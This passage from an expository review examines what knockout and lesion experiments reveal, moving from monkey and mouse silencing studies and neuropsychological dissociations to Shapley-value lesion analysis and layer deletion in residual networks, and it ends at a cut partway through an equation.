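The opposite error occurred in research on how monkeys make decisions. In a common experiment, a monkey watches moving dots or patches, judges their overall direction, and reports it by looking at one of two targets. Neurons in the middle temporal area (MT) respond to the motion. Neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) gradually raise or lower their firing rate as evidence about the direction builds up, which made LIP a leading candidate for where the brain weighs that evidence.

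Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, recorded from areas MT and LIP in monkeys, then silenced each with muscimol. They first measured choice probability, which is how well a neuron's activity predicts the monkey's choice when the stimulus is the same (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction). Choice probability averaged 0.54 in MT and 0.70 in LIP, so LIP activity was more closely tied to the monkeys' choices. But silencing MT lowered the monkeys' sensitivity to motion by 68.5% across six sessions, while silencing LIP lowered it by 3.7% across 21 sessions, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

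The drug worked in LIP. Electrodes confirmed that it had silenced the neurons, and when the monkeys could choose freely between two remembered targets, they chose the one on the affected side less often. Katz and colleagues also looked for compensation, but performance did not change in a way that suggested it, either within or across sessions. In six further sessions, they placed both targets on the affected side to reduce any help from the other hemisphere, and again saw no clear effect. They concluded that LIP does not appear critical for such decisions, though they allowed that other regions working in parallel might make LIP unnecessary.

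Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) did find an effect in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*. They mapped how far the relevant neurons extended in each of four monkeys, then silenced about 1.5 times as much cortex as Katz and colleagues had. Two monkeys judged moving dots, and two judged which of two targets had appeared first. In the first 100 trials after LIP was silenced on one side, all four chose the target on the opposite side less often than before. In sessions with a clear bias, they were right on only about 60% of trials when the target on the opposite side was correct, compared with 80% to 100% when the other target was correct.

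In most sessions, the bias then shrank over a few hundred trials and had almost gone by trial 500. It also weakened from session to session in the three monkeys that received muscimol. In the fourth monkey, the researchers used a virus to make LIP neurons sensitive to another drug, clozapine. The bias in this monkey depended strongly on the dose, which they varied between sessions, and they could not detect a trend across sessions.

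Recordings showed that LIP stayed silent throughout each session, so the recovery was not due to its neurons becoming active again. At the end, the researchers offered two of the monkeys a piece of fruit on each side of the mouth. Both still strongly preferred the piece on the unaffected side, even though they had overcome this bias in the task they had just performed hundreds of times.

Jeurissen and colleagues think their results readily explain the earlier null result. Katz and colleagues may have silenced only some of the relevant neurons, which would weaken the effect and let nearby LIP neurons compensate quickly. This is supported by one session in which Jeurissen and colleagues gave a monkey 8 microlitres of muscimol instead of the usual 20, and the drug had no effect on its choices. The explanation still requires compensation so fast, or an initial effect so small, that Katz and colleagues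 missed it. Jeurissen and colleagues also suggest that the more conspicuous motion in the earlier experiment may have let monkeys decide without building up evidence over time, in which case LIP would have contributed little to the decision.

Even if LIP contributes to the decision, its high choice probability was a poor guide to how much. Such signals can reach an area as feedback after the decision has formed elsewhere. *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* (2026) uses silencing to distinguish feedback from a contribution to the decision. The researchers measured how well electrical signals in MT and another visual area, V4, predicted monkeys' choices, then silenced the local neurons and measured again. They found that signals from different sources appear in different frequency bands. Silencing thus helps researchers interpret correlations, in addition to testing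 whether an animal can manage without a region.

### One hemisphere restores the other

The mouse premotor cortex can recover from a disruption in far less than a few hundred trials. While a mouse waits to make a planned movement, neurons there maintain a pattern of activity that depends on the movement. In *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, Li, Daie and colleagues (2016) used light to silence much of this area in one hemisphere. The network selectively restored the part of the activity that drives the coming movement, and it did so within a single trial, which left no time for relearning.

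When Li and colleagues silenced both hemispheres, the pattern did not return, so the information must have come from the intact side when they silenced only one. After they cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the hemispheres, each hemisphere could still maintain the pattern by itself. Both sides therefore hold the plan, and the connection between them lets one correct the other. This is closer to redundancy than to degeneracy, since the two sides are near copies. Unlike in the eye-movement case, where one structure replaced a lost one, the intact hemisphere restored activity in the disturbed one, which it could not have done after a permanent lesion.

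Monkeys may compensate just as fast for small disturbances. Jeurissen and colleagues cite an experiment in which monkeys compensated within a trial when light was used to suppress small clusters of neurons in MT. Katz and colleagues used muscimol in MT and produced a much larger deficit, which lasted for the session. Performance returned when they moved the stimulus to a part of the visual field that the drug had not affected.

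### Telling the mechanisms apart

These cases involve at least three kinds of recovery, which take different amounts of time.

| Mechanism | Typical time | Needs practice? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate rerouting through intact parts | Less than a second to seconds | No | Mouse premotor cortex |
| Homeostatic adjustment of excitability | Hours to days | No | HVC after loss of Nif |
| Relearning with other circuits or cues | Hundreds of trials to weeks | Yes | Probably monkey LIP |

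Recovery times overlap too much to identify the mechanism of recovery. Finches recovered their song within two days of losing Nif. Mice that lost the barrel cortex, which processes touch from the whiskers, also recovered a whisker task in about two days, but only with experience of the task, so withholding practice distinguishes the two cases.

For LIP, the evidence favours learning. The monkeys watched cartoons while the drug took effect, and testing began at least an hour after the infusion started, yet the bias was still there in the first 100 trials. It shrank as they worked. After at least three days off with LIP active again, they still began later sessions with a smaller bias. A homeostatic adjustment to LIP's silence should have reversed during those days. The preference for fruit on one side also makes a general recovery of downstream regions unlikely. This evidence is not conclusive,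 because the researchers did not compare monkeys that worked while LIP was silent with monkeys that rested.

Relearning does not have to involve a new brain region. In *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, a review of work on the auditory cortex, Slonina, Poole and Bizley (2022) point out that an animal may solve the same task with different cues. Suppose it has to tell a rising tone from a falling one. If the two tones cover the same frequencies, the animal must follow the change over time, and damage to the auditory cortex severely impairs its performance. If they overlap only partly, it can use the first and last frequencies instead, and the same damage has only a mild effect. Rewarding correct answers during silencing makes the animal more likely to switch cues, because it learns which strategies still work.

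Slonina and colleagues also question a rule that some researchers had drawn from the songbird work, that recovery from a permanent lesion shows the area was permissive. An animal can also recover from losing an instructive area if another circuit takes over its function. Recovery may also depend on the method of knockout. Mice regained the ability to tell pure tones apart within hours of losing their auditory cortex, but not when it was silenced with light for an equally long period. The injury may trigger repair processes that silencing does not.

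*Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* (Quintana, Bounds and colleagues, 2023; preprint updated September 2025) describes an experiment designed to separate these possibilities. In the same animals, researchers first silence an area briefly on some trials, then keep it silent for whole sessions until performance recovers, and finally return to brief silencing. If the area was permissive and downstream circuits have adjusted to its absence, brief silencing should no longer impair performance. If the deficit returns, the area was probably instructive.

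Researchers used light to silence the primary visual cortex (V1) in 13 mice that had learned to report faint patterns. Silencing V1 on a third of trials made the mice much less sensitive. The researchers then left the light on for entire sessions of about an hour each, for six days. By the first full day, the mice could detect patterns about as faint as they could with V1 working. When the researchers went back to silencing V1 on a third of trials, the deficit returned on the first day.

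Homeostasis does not fit this result well. Downstream areas that had adjusted to a silent V1 should have kept working during brief silencing too. V1 was active between sessions, so these areas might have readjusted overnight, but then the mice should also have started each day of continuous silencing badly. Instead, their hit rates at the start of a session matched those at the end of the one before. The mice had not switched permanently to another circuit either, because that would have protected them in the final stage. Quintana and colleagues conclude that V1 is the default circuit for this task and that mice use another one only when V1 is persistently unavailable. If so, recovery can also consist of a reversible switch to a learned alternative, which the three mechanisms in the table do not quite cover.

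The experiment does not exclude a simpler explanation, which needs no second circuit. Continuous light cut activity in V1 by 76%, so a faint signal remained. With V1 weakened on every trial, a mouse could learn to treat that signal as a sign that a pattern had appeared. Once most trials were normal again, it would go back to expecting a strong signal and miss the patterns on silenced trials. The researchers' lesion experiment is some evidence against this explanation, since mice whose V1 they had destroyed also regained much of their sensitivity. But those mice took about a week and never recovered fully, and they had also lost many neurons in the visual thalamus, which relays signals from the eyes to V1. A joint knockout could distinguish the two explanations. If another region had taken over, silencing that region should abolish the recovered performance when V1 is also silenced, but do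 little harm when V1 is working normally.

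## How lesion scientists learned to distrust single lesions

A mouse that detects faint patterns without V1 may be relying on a circuit that healthy mice don't use. If so, its recovery is a poor guide to how healthy mice see. Anyone who infers normal function from damage has to assume that such substitutions are rare, or at least that researchers can recognise them. Neuropsychologists argued over these assumptions through the 1980s and 1990s. Other researchers later made single lesions in artificial systems they could inspect completely, and found that some of the conclusions one would naturally draw from the lesions were false.

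### Subtraction and locality

Neuropsychologists study patients with brain damage partly to learn how healthy minds work. Caramazza (1986), in *On drawing inferences about the structure of normal cognitive systems*, defended this practice on the assumption that a patient's cognitive system is the normal one with a local change. He called this assumption transparency, and others call it subtractivity. Fischer-Baum and Campana (2017), in *Neuroplasticity and the logic of cognitive neuropsychology*, quote Max Coltheart's version, in which the mind is a diagram of boxes and arrows, and damage can impair or delete a box or an arrow but not add one. Caramazza had conceded in 1984 that if the remaining parts reorganised into something new, patients would be irrelevant to the study of normal cognition.

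Fischer-Baum and Campana argue that the brain's reorganisation after damage doesn't refute the assumption, which is about cognitive functions and not about where the brain carries them out. When a stroke damages the left-hemisphere region that responds most to written words, scans often find extra activity in the matching region on the right. The right side may have taken over the same function, or the patient may be relying on a weak right-hemisphere pathway that everyone has. The extra activity may even be a hindrance, since magnetic pulses that disrupted such regions improved the speech of some patients with language disorders. But other patients lost their recovered abilities after a second stroke on that side. None of these possible explanations for the extra activity requires a new kind of cognitive part.

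Relocation makes it harder to map functions onto the brain. If a neighbouring region takes over a function completely, patients with damage to the original region will perform normally. A researcher comparing lesions with symptoms would wrongly conclude that the original region was never solely responsible for the function.

Farah (1994), in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, attacked a different assumption, which she called locality: that the undamaged components go on functioning as they did before the damage. The earlier two-component network, in which B makes up for the loss of A, shows how locality differs from subtraction. Subtraction holds exactly, because removing A adds no part and changes no rule. But locality fails if functioning as before means producing the same output, because B now writes 2 instead of 0. One could say that B still functions as before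 because it follows the same rule, but B's output is what matters when A's importance is measured by the drop in the network's output.

*Local representations without the locality assumption*, by critics of Farah, accepts her case against locality but denies that this requires accepting her preferred alternative, in which networks spread each piece of information over many units. It adds that many neuropsychologists had already stopped relying on locality. In *More interactions on the interactive brain*, Farah (1997) complained that readers had exaggerated her claim, which was only that modularity does not always hold.

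### Double dissociations

Suppose a patient reads regular words well and irregular words badly. This pattern, called a single dissociation, is weak evidence that the two kinds of word depend on different parts of the brain. Irregular words may just be harder, so that any damage affects them first. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, reproduced the pattern in simulated neural networks that had no separate parts for the two kinds of item. The networks learned items that followed a consistent rule before they learned exceptions, and they lost the exceptions first when he removed connections at random.

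A double dissociation adds a patient with the opposite problem. Bullinaria describes KT, who could read all the regular and invented words in a test but only 47% of the irregular words, and WB, who could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest invented ones. Difficulty alone can't explain this pair, because each patient failed at something the other did well. Neuropsychologists commonly inferred from such pairs that whole-word recognition and sounding out are separate modules.

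Some apparent double dissociations need no such explanation. For example, two tasks might draw on one resource. A mildly injured patient might score 90% on task X and 70% on task Y, while a severely injured patient scores 30% on X and 50% on Y. The first patient does better on X and the second does better on Y, but only because performance on X falls more steeply as the resource shrinks. Researchers can recognise this artefact because the mildly injured patient scores higher on both tasks.

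Even a genuine double dissociation can make two tasks look far more separate than they are. In *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, Chater considers two tasks whose mechanisms overlap almost completely. If each task also needs one small part of its own, separately damaging those parts will produce a perfect double dissociation.

In 1995 the psychologist David Plaut produced a double dissociation between concrete words, such as "table", and abstract words, such as "justice", in a network that had no module for either. A patient known as CAV had read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, while another, PW, had read 67% of concrete words and 13% of abstract ones. Each patient did better than the other on one kind of word, so a single shared resource does not explain both results.

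Plaut used a network from *Deep dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1993). According to Bullinaria, it learned to pronounce 40 words by way of their meanings. The letters of a word activated a layer of ten hidden units, which activated some of the 98 units that stood for features of meaning. These meaning units exchanged signals with ten "clean-up" units until the pattern settled into the word's exact meaning, and further layers turned the meaning into sounds. Concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract words.

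Cutting connections between the letters and the hidden units mainly harmed abstract words, while cutting connections to the clean-up units mainly harmed concrete words. *Commentary on Thomas* explains that concrete words, which have richer meanings, made better use of the looping connections and so depended less on the direct path from the letters. Every word used both sets of connections, although standard reasoning would have inferred one module for abstract words and another for concrete words.

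Bullinaria thinks the only real disagreement here is over the word "module". The two lesion sites did contribute differently to the two kinds of word, as the traditional inference requires. This seems right, and it limits how far Plaut's result undermines that inference. The double dissociation was a reliable sign that two parts of the network did different jobs. But the jobs were finding a rough meaning and cleaning it up, and nobody could have inferred those from the patients' scores for abstract and concrete words.

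Other simulations are harder to reconcile with the traditional view because damage to a single place produced opposite deficits. Malharin and Magnuson (2023), in *Double dissociations emerge in a "flat" attractor network*, note that this happened in Plaut's network too, when random lesions to the same pathway removed different connections. They built a simpler network that mapped the sounds of 80 words directly onto meanings, trained ten versions of it, and randomly damaged ten copies of each. Damage to the connections between sounds and meanings produced double dissociations among the copies at every level of damage from 10% to 80%. Damage to the connections among the meaning units impaired only concrete words.

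Network size may be part of the reason. Bullinaria found that in small networks a single unit can matter so much that random damage produces dissociations in any direction. These dissociations disappeared when he used tens or hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task needed, unless some items were much more frequent than others. Brains have many neurons, so this source of double dissociations may matter less in patients than in simulations.

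Selection bias is a concern when studying a system of any size. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes apparent double dissociations in a network with a single mechanism as the two tails of a bell curve. Neuropsychologists look for striking patients, so they sample from the tails. When Plaut and Shallice wrote, CAV was the only known patient who read abstract words better than concrete ones, so half of the double dissociation rested on one person.

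### The "Donkey Kong transistor"

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried lesions on a system that engineers understand completely. They used an accurate simulation of all 3,510 transistors in the MOS 6502, the processor of early home computers such as the Apple I. The simulated chip could start three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They disabled one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame.

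| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The counts add up to 3,511, so one of them must be off by one.)

The 186 transistors in the second row carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits. None of them was designed for Donkey Kong, which came out in 1981, six years after the chip went on sale. If only Donkey Kong's opening instructions need a particular transistor to carry a digit, only Donkey Kong will fail without it, though a fourth game that needed the same operation would fail too. A lesion scientist who knew nothing about computers might conclude from such failures that some of the transistors are Donkey Kong transistors and others are Space Invaders transistors.

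Donkey Kong really does need that transistor to start, but it is a mistake to name the transistor after the only game that failed without it. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would have been more informative if they could have controlled exactly which instructions the chip was executing, for instance by making it repeat one arithmetic operation. Neuroscientists can rarely do the equivalent, because almost any behaviour involves many operations at once.

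Some of the 1,565 transistors with no effect may be irrelevant to starting these games, and others may have a substitute. Still others may normally be on whenever their state matters, so forcing them on changes nothing, though forcing them off might have stopped every game.

Knocking out transistors together could reveal the substitutes, although the 1,565 transistors alone form more than 1.2 million pairs. It would not help with the Donkey Kong problem, which comes from testing too few behaviours.

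### Shapley values

Researchers who knock out several parts at once need a way to combine the results. *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues, 2004) adapts one from game theory. In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a group's earnings fairly among its members when each member's contribution depends on who else is in the group. The lesion version, called multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis, treats the parts of a network as the members and the network's performance as the earnings.

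Let $v(S)$ be the performance when the parts in the set $S$ are intact and all the others are knocked out. Start with everything knocked out and restore the parts one by one in some order $R$. When part $i$ comes back, the parts before it in the order, $S_i(R)$, are already working, so its contribution is the improvement it makes to them. Its Shapley value is the average of this improvement over all $n!$ possible orders of the $n$ parts:

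$$\gamma_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\Big[v\big(S_i(R)\cup\{i\}\big) - v\big(S_i(R)\big)\Big].$$

Components A and B can be restored in two orders. Whichever is restored first raises the output from 0 to 2, and the other then adds nothing. Each component therefore contributes 2 in one order and 0 in the other, so its Shapley value is 1.

Single knockouts gave both components an importance of 0, whereas the Shapley values add up to 2, the full output. The Shapley values also distinguish B from an irrelevant component such as N, which would get 0 because it would not change the output in any order.

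The correction gives A and B equal credit, even though in the intact network A writes 2 and B writes nothing. This is because the formula uses only the performance of each combination, and A alone performs exactly as well as B alone, so several quite different networks have the same values.

| Network | Only A intact | Only B intact | Both intact | Loss from knocking out A, B | Shapley values of A, B | Interaction |
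|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is a dormant backup for A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | −2 |
| A and B are copies feeding an OR gate | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | −2 |
| A and B each add 1 to the output | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| A does all the work and B is irrelevant | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 0 |

The last column gives the interaction from joint knockouts with its sign reversed, which is the output with both parts intact minus the two outputs with only one intact. It distinguishes parts that substitute for each other from parts whose contributions add up. It can't distinguish a backup from a copy, because those two rows match in every column. To find out that A was producing the output, a researcher has to look at what A and B write when neither is knocked out.

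The choice of replacement still matters. If A writes 2 on every input, both components get a Shapley value of 0 under mean ablation.

### When a second lesion repairs the first

In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) compared Shapley values with single knockouts in a network that plays Space Invaders. An evolutionary algorithm designed the network, which has 19 neurons and 51 connections. It averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random moves and 1,652 for human players. Its connection strengths were fixed, so the network could not relearn after a lesion.

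Cutting the connection from one neuron back to itself did more damage than cutting any other single connection. But knocking out that whole neuron, including this connection and ten others, did no harm. Fakhar and Hilgetag explained this by the neuron's role, which is to select "no action". An input drives the neuron, and its connection to itself inhibits it. When they cut only the self-connection, the neuron became dominant and the player mostly stood still. When they also cut the connection from the input, nothing drove the neuron and the score recovered.

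The classic example of what neuroscientists call a paradoxical lesion effect is the Sprague effect, first described in cats in the 1960s, in which a second brain lesion partly or completely restores behaviour that an earlier lesion had disrupted. Backups produce the opposite pattern, because they hide the loss from the first knockout until a second knockout removes them too.

A simplified version shows how Shapley values handle this. A player scores 1 if it moves and 0 if it stands still. It stands still only when the input connection is intact and the self-connection is lesioned.

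| Intact connections | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1 |
| Self-connection only | 1 |
| Input connection only | 0 |
| Both | 1 |

Restoring the self-connection first changes nothing, while restoring it second raises the score from 0 to 1, so its Shapley value is ½. Restoring the input connection first lowers the score from 1 to 0, while restoring it second changes nothing, so its value is −½. Knocking out one connection at a time would give 1 for the self-connection and 0 for the input connection. Fakhar and Hilgetag also found a large negative value for the input connection in the real network, where it had seemed unimportant when they cut it alone.

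They conclude that single lesions give biased results and that Shapley values capture contributions more accurately. But the input connection does no harm in the intact network, because the self-connection counteracts it. Its negative value describes what it would do if the self-connection were missing, much as B's value of 1 describes what B would do without A. Whether the Shapley value is more accurate depends on whether one wants to know how the intact network plays or how its parts behave across many kinds of damage.

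The formula gives most of its weight to damaged networks. A part's contribution equals its single-knockout effect only when that part is restored last. In a network of 19 neurons, a given neuron comes last in one of every 19 orders. In the other 18, its contribution is measured in a network that is missing at least one other neuron, and often most of them.

This may also explain a mismatch that Fakhar and Hilgetag count against single lesions. They measured how much each single lesion changed the correlations between neurons' activity. Lesions that changed the correlations more also tended to lower the score more, but the size of the change was unrelated to Shapley values. They thought the link between correlation changes and score drops gave false confidence in the single-lesion ranking. But both measurements compare the intact network with one missing a single part, so they could easily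 agree with each other and not with Shapley values, which average over heavily damaged networks.

The no-action neuron is harder to explain. It had the highest Shapley value of any neuron, which the researchers attribute to its self-connection. But knocking out the neuron removes both the self-connection and the input connection, and they report that removing both is harmless. The mechanism they found explains the values of the two connections better than it explains why the neuron ranked highest.

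### The cost of testing combinations

A system with $n$ parts has $2^n$ combinations of intact and missing parts. The 19 neurons of the Space Invaders network have 524,288 combinations, and its 51 connections have about 2 × 10¹⁵. Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2006) noted that earlier versions of the analysis were limited to small systems because they required measuring or estimating performance under every combination. They proposed less demanding variants for large systems.

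Averaging over a random sample of orders saves work. Fakhar and Hilgetag used 1,000 orders for the neurons and 1,000 for the connections, which required about 70,000 different combinations of lesions. Halving the typical error of such an average takes four times as many orders, however many parts the system has. In the A-and-B network, each order gives A either 0 or 2, so the standard error is 0.1 after 100 random orders and about 0.03 after 1,000. *A general framework for characterizing optimal communication in brain networks* reports that 1,000 orders gave almost exactly the same values as 10,000 in simulated brain networks.

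Measuring interactions takes more computation, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of parts. The 51 connections form 1,275 pairs, so Fakhar and Hilgetag cut the sample to 100 orders. To avoid false positives, they considered only interactions more than two standard deviations from the average, a threshold they admit was arbitrary.

Biologists can seldom run even a sample of this size. Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, used published data from another team that had destroyed sensory neurons in a small worm, *C. elegans*, with a laser. Eight pairs of neurons allow 256 combinations, and the data covered 31. They trained a statistical model on those 31 to predict the rest, and it explained 65% to 80% of the variation in results left out of its training, depending on which chemical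 the worms were seeking. One pair, called ASH, had a negative value, and researchers later found in experiments that it helps worms avoid toxic chemicals.

Kaufman and colleagues argue that the Shapley values should be more accurate than the individual predictions, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in the average. The errors cancel only if the model's predictions aren't consistently too high or too low. If a backup starts working only after two particular losses, and none of the measured worms had lost both, the predictions could be consistently off in one direction.

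Artificial networks avoid this problem because an experimenter can restore every part and start again. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. Knocking them out one after another in 1,000 random orders would mean testing about 144,000 damaged versions of the model, and knocking out every pair of heads would mean testing 10,296.

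## Deleting layers from residual networks and transformers

GPT-2 small has only 12 layers, so knocking out whole layers leaves far fewer combinations to test than knocking out single heads. Researchers first did this to image classifiers, then to language models. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) reports that a trained network classified images almost as well after a single layer was deleted. The paper explains this by comparing the network to an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are averaged. Later work has largely reproduced the result in language models but has given less support to the explanation.

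### From three modules to eight paths

A residual network is a chain of modules with residual connections. If $y_{i-1}$ is the input to module $i$ and $f_i$ is the module's computation, then

$$y_i = y_{i-1} + f_i(y_{i-1}).$$

Veit and colleagues substituted this formula into itself until only the network's original input, $y_0$, remained. For three modules, the result is

$$y_3 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\big) + f_3\Big(y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\big)\Big).$$

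At each module, a signal can go through the computation or skip it along the residual connection. Three modules therefore give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths from input to output, and $n$ modules give $2^n$. A network without residual connections has only one path through its layers, so deleting any layer breaks it.

If a residual network has three modules and each multiplies its input by 0.1, adding each module's output to its input makes the network's output (1 + 0.1) × (1 + 0.1) × (1 + 0.1) = 1.331 times the original input. Multiplying out the brackets gives eight terms, one for each path through the network.

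| Modules on the path | Number of paths | Each contributes | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Deleting any one module removes four of the eight paths but reduces the output by only 9%, from 1.331 to 1.21. If each module multiplied its input by 1 instead, all eight paths would contribute equally and the same deletion would halve the output, so the damage can't be predicted from the number of lost paths alone.

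Real modules are not linear, so the idea of a path applies only loosely. The third module receives a sum, and its response to that sum differs from the sum of its responses to the parts. The output of a real network therefore doesn't split into $2^n$ separate contributions.

### Deleting and shuffling modules

Veit and colleagues trained a 110-layer residual network with 54 two-layer modules on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They deleted one module at a time, left its residual connection in place, and measured the error on test images without retraining. For comparison, they deleted single layers from a 15-layer VGG network, an older design without residual connections.

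Deleting any single layer of the VGG network reduced it to chance, which is 90% error with ten classes. Deleting a single residual module usually made no noticeable difference. The exceptions were the downsampling modules, which shrink the height and width of the network's internal image, and deleting one of these had only a modest effect. A 200-layer residual network trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, gave similar results, though deleting a downsampling module did somewhat more damage.

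The researchers then deleted several modules at random, and the error rose smoothly with the number deleted. It was around 20% with ten of the 54 modules deleted, and performance dropped severely with 20 deleted. They describe the loss from up to ten deletions as slight, which seems an understatement, since 20% is about three times the intact network's error of 6.1%.

"Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks" states that ten deletions leave roughly a millionth of the original paths. This is an arithmetic error, because ten deletions leave $2^{44}$ of $2^{54}$ paths, or one in 1,024. Leaving about one in a million would take 20 deletions.

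In a third experiment, they swapped randomly chosen pairs of modules, leaving the downsampling modules in place. Error again rose smoothly as the order moved further from the original, even though a shuffled network applies some late computations before early ones, in sequences that never occurred in training.

Stochastic depth is a training method in which each step uses only a random subset of the modules, so the network is trained to work without the rest. Veit and colleagues had not used this method for the lesioned network. When they repeated the single deletions on a network trained with stochastic depth, it was only slightly more resilient, mainly at the downsampling modules; ordinary training had already made most single modules dispensable.

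### Which paths matter for training

The number of paths that go through $x$ of the 54 modules is the binomial coefficient $\binom{54}{x}$, which is largest when $x = 27$. More than 95% of paths go through 19 to 35 modules. To find out which path lengths matter for training, Veit and colleagues ran a batch of images forward through the whole network. They then sent the gradient, the signal that training uses to adjust the weights, back along a single random path and measured how much of it reached the input. They did this 1,000 times for each path length.

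The gradient shrank roughly exponentially as paths grew longer, but long paths are far more common. Multiplying the average gradient per path by the number of paths of each length showed that almost all of the total gradient came from paths of 5 to 17 modules, which make up only 0.45% of all paths.

To check this, they trained a new network from scratch with a random 23 of its 54 modules active at each step. Paths through 23 modules average 11.5 modules in length, and more than 99% of them have between 5 and 17. The network's error was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for ordinary training, and the difference was not statistically significant. Training therefore doesn't need the long paths. A network with only 23 modules might still do worse, because in this experiment the active modules changed at every step and all 54 received training.

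Deletions mostly remove long paths, because a path survives only if it uses none of the deleted modules. When $d$ of $n$ modules are deleted, the fraction of paths of length $x$ that survive is

$$\frac{\binom{n-d}{x}}{\binom{n}{x}}.$$

If ten of a residual network's 54 modules are deleted, the fraction of paths of length 5 that remain intact is (44 × 43 × 42 × 41 × 40) / (54 × 53 × 52 × 51 × 50), or about 34%.

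| Path length | 1 module deleted | 10 deleted | 20 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91% | 34% | 9% |
| 10 | 81% | 10% | 0.5% |
| 17 | 69% | 1.5% | 0.005% |
| 27 | 50% | 0.04% | almost none |

Veit and colleagues use this formula to argue that the network copes with ten deletions because many paths of 5 to 17 modules are still valid. About 1.5 trillion of these paths remain, but that is less than 2% of the intact network's 82 trillion or so. Most of the intact network's paths in this range are close to 17 modules long, and paths that long rarely avoid all ten deletions.

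### Problems with the ensemble reading

Averaging helps a great deal when an ensemble grows from one model to ten, but hardly at all once it is very large. The intact network has about 18,000 trillion paths, and 18 trillion remain after ten deletions. If the paths were anything like independent members of an ensemble, the two averages would be practically indistinguishable, but the deletions tripled the error.

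The paths are not independent, because they are all built from the same 54 modules. Each module lies on exactly half of the paths, so one bad module affects half of the ensemble's supposed members. Deleting any one module also removes the same number of paths, so path counts don't explain why the downsampling modules matter more than the others. Veit and colleagues concede that residual networks are not strict ensembles and claim only that they behave similarly.

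The ensemble comparison works better if each module counts as a member. Deleting one of 54 modules then removes about 2% of the ensemble, which fits both the small effect of single deletions and the smooth rise in error as more are deleted. But unlike the members of an ordinary ensemble, each module takes the sum of everything before it as input. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) objected in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* that the ensemble reading does not explain how a module keeps working when its input has changed.

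### Refining one estimate

Greff and colleagues proposed that successive modules refine a single estimate of the same features. On this view, the network computes a new kind of feature only where it changes the dimensions of its internal representation, and the modules between two such changes form a stage. Deleting a module within a stage gives the next one a slightly worse version of its usual input. In a VGG network, each layer computes new features, so deleting one gives the next layer the wrong kind of input. The proposal explains why the downsampling modules matter more, and why shuffling modules within a stage does limited harm.

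Under this theory, the average of $a^k - A$ over many images should be zero, where $A$ is the value that a feature converges towards and $a^k$ is its value after module $k$. Early estimates may be noisy, but they should not be consistently too high or too low. Greff and colleagues tested this on a 50-layer residual network with 5,000 ImageNet photographs. The average error was close to zero in the first three of the network's four stages, and its spread shrank from one module to the next. The last stage, which has only three modules, tended to underestimate the features.

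The shrinking spread is weak evidence if the last output of a stage is used in place of $A$, because even a random walk gets closer to its own endpoint. Greff and colleagues give more persuasive evidence by reproducing other researchers' pictures of the image patches that most strongly activated one unit. In the first module of a stage, three of the top nine patches were light sources and six were shiny highlights. Later in the same stage, eight of the nine were highlights.

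Refinement and averaging predict different results from a deletion. Under refinement, suppose five modules together move a value from 0 towards 8, and each adds half of the remaining distance. They write 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25, for a total of 7.75. If we delete the second module, the other four write 4, 2, 1 and 0.5, for a total of 7.5. The deleted module had written 2, but the output falls by only 0.25 because each later module starts further from 8 and therefore writes more. In the terms used earlier, the module has a direct effect of 2 and a total effect of 0.25, so self-repair is 1.75.

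If each module computed its contribution from the original input alone, the deletion would not change the other four contributions, and the output would fall by the full 2.

The 2016 experiments could not distinguish these cases, because Veit and colleagues measured only classification error and did not check whether later modules had changed their outputs. Most modules might also have added so little that there was nothing to repair. Classification error would not show small losses either, because it changes only when the network's top-ranked class changes.

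*Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* (Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues, 2017) measured how much each module changed its input in four image classifiers. Late modules changed it little. In two of the networks, the first few modules changed it a great deal (the first module's output was up to twice the size of its input), and deleting them was catastrophic. In the other two, including the 110-layer design that Veit and colleagues used, no single deletion was as damaging.

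Jastrzębski and colleagues attribute the difference to the extra layers that these two networks have on the shortcuts between stages. These layers make much of the change to the representation, so the ordinary modules can refine it. The 2016 experiment left such layers in place when it deleted a module, so part of the network's apparent robustness may come from sparing some of its most important layers.

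They also gave a mathematical reason to expect refinement. If $F_j(h_j)$ is what module $j$ adds to the representation $h_j$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss (the quantity that training reduces), then for small additions

$$\mathcal{L}(h_L) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_i) + \sum_{j=i}^{L-1} F_j(h_j)\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(h_j)}{\partial h_j}.$$

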